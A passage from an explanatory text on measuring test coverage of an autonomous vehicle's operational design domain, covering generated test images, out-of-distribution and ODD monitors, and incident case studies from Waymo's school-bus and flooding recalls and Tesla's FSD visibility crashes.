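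The developer did not draw these runs at random from expected operation, so the rule of three does not apply to them, and 300 failures do not imply a high failure rate. The failures may all be slight variations of one scene. The developer can group the failures by cell, then run random tests within each affected cell to estimate how often the detector fails there.

### Filling empty cells with generated images

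A developer can fill empty cells in the grid by generating images from written descriptions. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) gives "child crossing in fog" as an example of a rare scene that text-to-image models can produce. It also reports that, in earlier work, fine-tuning a model for a specific domain often makes its images look better but can make interactions between vehicles and pedestrians less accurate. Inaccurate interactions may matter little for a network that only finds people in single images, but they are a problem for one that has to predict whether the child will stop.

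Nuro, a developer of automated driving technology, describes using synthetic scenes to fill gaps in coverage as part of its practice. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows one such scene, generated from a written description. A Nuro job advertisement describes a wider programme, in which engineers break down a hierarchy of scenarios and use statistical models to draw conclusions from test data. Such a hierarchy might divide "pedestrian crossing" into people at marked crossings and people who step out between parked cars. Both sources are the company's descriptions of its own method, so they are not independent evidence that generated scenes expose the failures that occur on the road.

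Generated images can raise a coverage figure quickly. If the pedestrian detector has real examples in 480 of its 540 cells and generated ones in the other 60, coverage is 89 per cent with real images alone and 100 per cent with both. An assessor needs to see both figures. Someone also has to check the generated images against their descriptions, because a generator may leave out a child or produce light mist instead of fog.

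Even a correctly labelled image can give the wrong test result. The detector might fail because of a flaw in the image, which wastes an engineer's time, or it might pass because the generated fog is easier to see through than real fog. The second error is more dangerous, and it limits what a simulation can establish:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of scenes that pass in simulation but fail in reality.

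Suppose the detector passes 3,000 random simulated scenes, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its simulated failure rate. The developer then rebuilds 200 random real scenes in the simulator and finds none that the detector passes in simulation but fails in reality. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.5 per cent on the rate of such scenes, so the bound on the real failure rate is 1.6 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. More simulated tests could lower only the 0.1 per cent. If the detector also passed all 200 real scenes, those scenes alone would have given a bound of 1.5 per cent.

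Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures than for proving that few remain. The developer also cannot compare generated images with real scenes in the cells where the comparison is needed most, because it generated images for those cells only for lack of real ones.

### Two kinds of monitor

Once the system is in use, an ODD monitor compares measured conditions, such as rain rate, speed and location, with the specification. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input, or the network's response to it, resembles those seen in training.

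Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested a monitor of the second kind. They used three networks that assign every pixel of a street image to one of 19 classes, such as road or person. All three had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street images grouped by city. For each class, the researchers took up to a million correctly classified training pixels and calculated the mean μ and covariance S of the networks' output scores. A new pixel with scores o then has the distance

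distance = √((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

from the class that the network assigned to it. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single score is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If road pixels usually score 0.90 for "road" with a standard deviation of 0.05, a pixel that scores 0.60 is 6 units away. The monitor rejects every pixel beyond a chosen threshold.

Henriksson and colleagues measured risk as one minus the overlap between predicted and true regions. They also report "coverage", by which they mean the share of labelled pixels for which the system accepts a prediction. This is unrelated to coverage of an ODD. The invented example below shows how the two figures change together for the class "road".

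| Pixels | Before | Rejected | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, classified as road | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| Something else, classified as road | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Road, classified as something else | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Something else, classified correctly as not road | 1,000 | 280 | 720 |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |

The monitor reduces risk from 20 per cent (1 − 800/1,000) to 12 per cent (1 − 600/680) and the share of accepted pixels from 100 to 70 per cent. It removes 120 errors but also discards 480 correct classifications.

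The researchers set two example requirements, a risk of at most 15 per cent and acceptance of at least half the pixels. The networks' published scores on the Cityscapes validation images correspond to an average risk of 17.5 to 19.9 per cent, so on average none would meet the risk requirement without rejecting some pixels. The study found that rejection could greatly reduce risk but lowered the share of pixels accepted. The same was true for images from three other collections, recorded in places such as Karlsruhe, the United States and Israel.

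However, an average over pixels can hide the most dangerous losses. A distant pedestrian fills so little of the image that a monitor could reject every pixel of the pedestrian and still meet both requirements. The monitor's distance measure also depends only on the network's output scores. If the network misclassifies a dark coat as road and gives it typical road scores, the monitor will accept the error.

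### Why the two monitors can disagree

An ODD monitor uses the conditions people listed, while an out-of-distribution monitor depends on the data the network was trained on. The pedestrian detector could encounter inputs that fall within both the ODD and the training distribution, only one of them, or neither.

| | Resembles the training data | Does not resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | An ordinary street on a dry day | A person in a carnival costume on the same street |
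| Outside the ODD | The same street at 70 km/h, above the 50 km/h limit | A street covered in snow |

Speed barely changes a single image, so the second monitor has no basis for rejecting the street at 70 km/h. The costume changes the image but none of the six parameters. The study by Henriksson and colleagues has a similar mismatch. They treated the Karlsruhe images as outliers because details such as the camera setup differed from Cityscapes, but an ODD written for German streets could include most of them.

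Engineers should examine inputs on which the monitors disagree and in-ODD images that an autoencoder's filter rejects. But most alarms will be false if exits from the ODD are rare. Suppose a car spends one minute in 1,000 outside its ODD, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of those minutes and 1 per cent of the others. The monitor will raise about ten false alarms for each correct one, so the car can't make an emergency stop at every alarm.

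*Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020) proposes measuring the share of ODD exits that the vehicle detects. One of its examples is a car designed for Las Vegas that encounters a rare snowfall. The vehicle has no record of exits it failed to detect, so engineers have to find them by investigating incidents. If a fleet logs 96 exits and investigators discover four more, the measured detection rate is 96 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, because an undetected exit that causes no incident is not counted.

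### The school-bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 driverless vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. The cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus, but then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The main record is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, so the explanation of the cause is Waymo's.

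Waymo's software included features to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. These features had not caused cars waiting for school buses to drive on until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and a corrected version reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

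Waymo had designed features for school buses, so they were already a listed condition. The tests more plausibly missed a combination, because the fault required a stopped bus, a car that was already yielding and software that classified the car as blocking a priority vehicle. But that classification is an internal state of the software, so a grid of outside conditions would have no parameter for it. Earlier school-bus tests could also have covered the right cell of the grid and passed, because the older prediction method did not trigger the fault. The report does not describe Waymo's tests, so it is unclear whether they lacked the combination, lacked variation within it or were out of date.

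The fault was also rare enough for a large road test to miss. NHTSA (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week when it opened its inquiry. The citations fell within about seven weeks, so there was roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If the fault had occurred at that rate, a million miles of representative driving would have missed it about 43 per cent of the time. The actual rate was higher, because at least the first known case led to no citation.

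Incidents continued after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. In daylight and clear weather, on a dry road, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

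This would be one of the easiest cells on a grid of weather and light. The car requested help, but the human assistant gave the wrong answer. The preliminary account does not explain why, so the gap might lie in what the assistant could see, in training or in the procedure. Testing the car's perception alone would not have covered any of these. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

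### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to remain ready to take over. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to monitor for conditions that degraded the cameras' performance. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from NHTSA's inquiry into the system, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that this software fails to detect problems such as glare or to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

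A warning can come too late to help. At 90 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to take over and then brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 95 metres before stopping. The warning therefore has to come at least 3.8 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle at that speed. A monitor that recognised every patch of glare only one second before impact would always warn too late, but it would still have a perfect detection rate if late warnings counted as detections.

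Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. Missing labels can hide gaps after release as well as before it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

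Tesla had evidently included poor visibility as a parameter, because it had built a monitor for it. The gap may have been variation within a cell. A label such as "glare: yes" could cover both a low sun that slightly reduces contrast and one that hides the car ahead. The gap may also have been a combination of parameters, since NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions where FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

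The record does not show whether the failures came from bins that were too wide, from untested combinations or from a monitor that reacted too slowly in conditions Tesla had already tested. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise and how severe conditions must be before it hands control back to the driver. It also asked for detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The answers could show which of these explanations is correct.

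### How a new condition changes the coverage figure

After an incident, a developer can add the newly found condition to the ODD or exclude it. Waymo chose exclusion as an interim measure after one of its cars encountered a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted operation at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

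Excluding a condition from the operational design domain need not lower coverage, but the vehicle then has to avoid that condition, as with heavy rain in the motorway example. Waymo based its restrictions on weather and maps, which it used to predict where water might be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

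An ODD can also change several times within a year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April and others that drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and began resuming it with new software on 25 June. After further incidents, California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, CBS News reported. A coverage figure for "the ODD" would refer to different sets of roads in May, July and late November.

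These incidents also show that a single label can be too broad. A grid with one bin for "freeway construction zone" would group the closed ramps with the coned-off lanes. If the developer splits the bin, the existing examples may be too few for either new bin.

Suppose each of the pedestrian detector's 540 cells contains exactly the required 20 examples, and a field incident then reveals a problem with glare or airborne dust.

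| Change to the ODD | Cells | Covered cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 540 | 100% |
| Add "airborne dust: no/yes", with dust possible only in dry weather | 720 | 540 | 75% |
| Split "sun in view" into mild and severe glare, with all existing examples mild | 648 | 540 | 83% |
| Make the same split, with 16 mild and 4 severe examples in each old cell | 648 | 432 | 67% |
| Exclude sun in the camera's view | 432 | 432 | 100% |

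Dust adds 180 cells because a third of the original cells are dry. The fourth row shows lower coverage than the third, although its data are more varied, because neither 16 nor 4 examples reach the minimum of 20. The developer cannot calculate any of the three middle rows until someone labels the old images for dust or glare.

The size of the drop also depends on the measure. With dust added, pairwise coverage falls only from 100 to 91 per cent, because the data still contain 165 of the 182 possible pairs. If dust occurs in 0.5 per cent of encounters, coverage weighted by expected frequency falls to 99.5 per cent. All of these figures exclude conditions that are still unlisted, whose total probability is part of the missing mass.

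Adding dust to the list changes neither the detector nor its data, but the developer must lower its published coverage from 100 to 75 per cent. A competitor with identical data that never investigates the incident can keep reporting 100 per cent.
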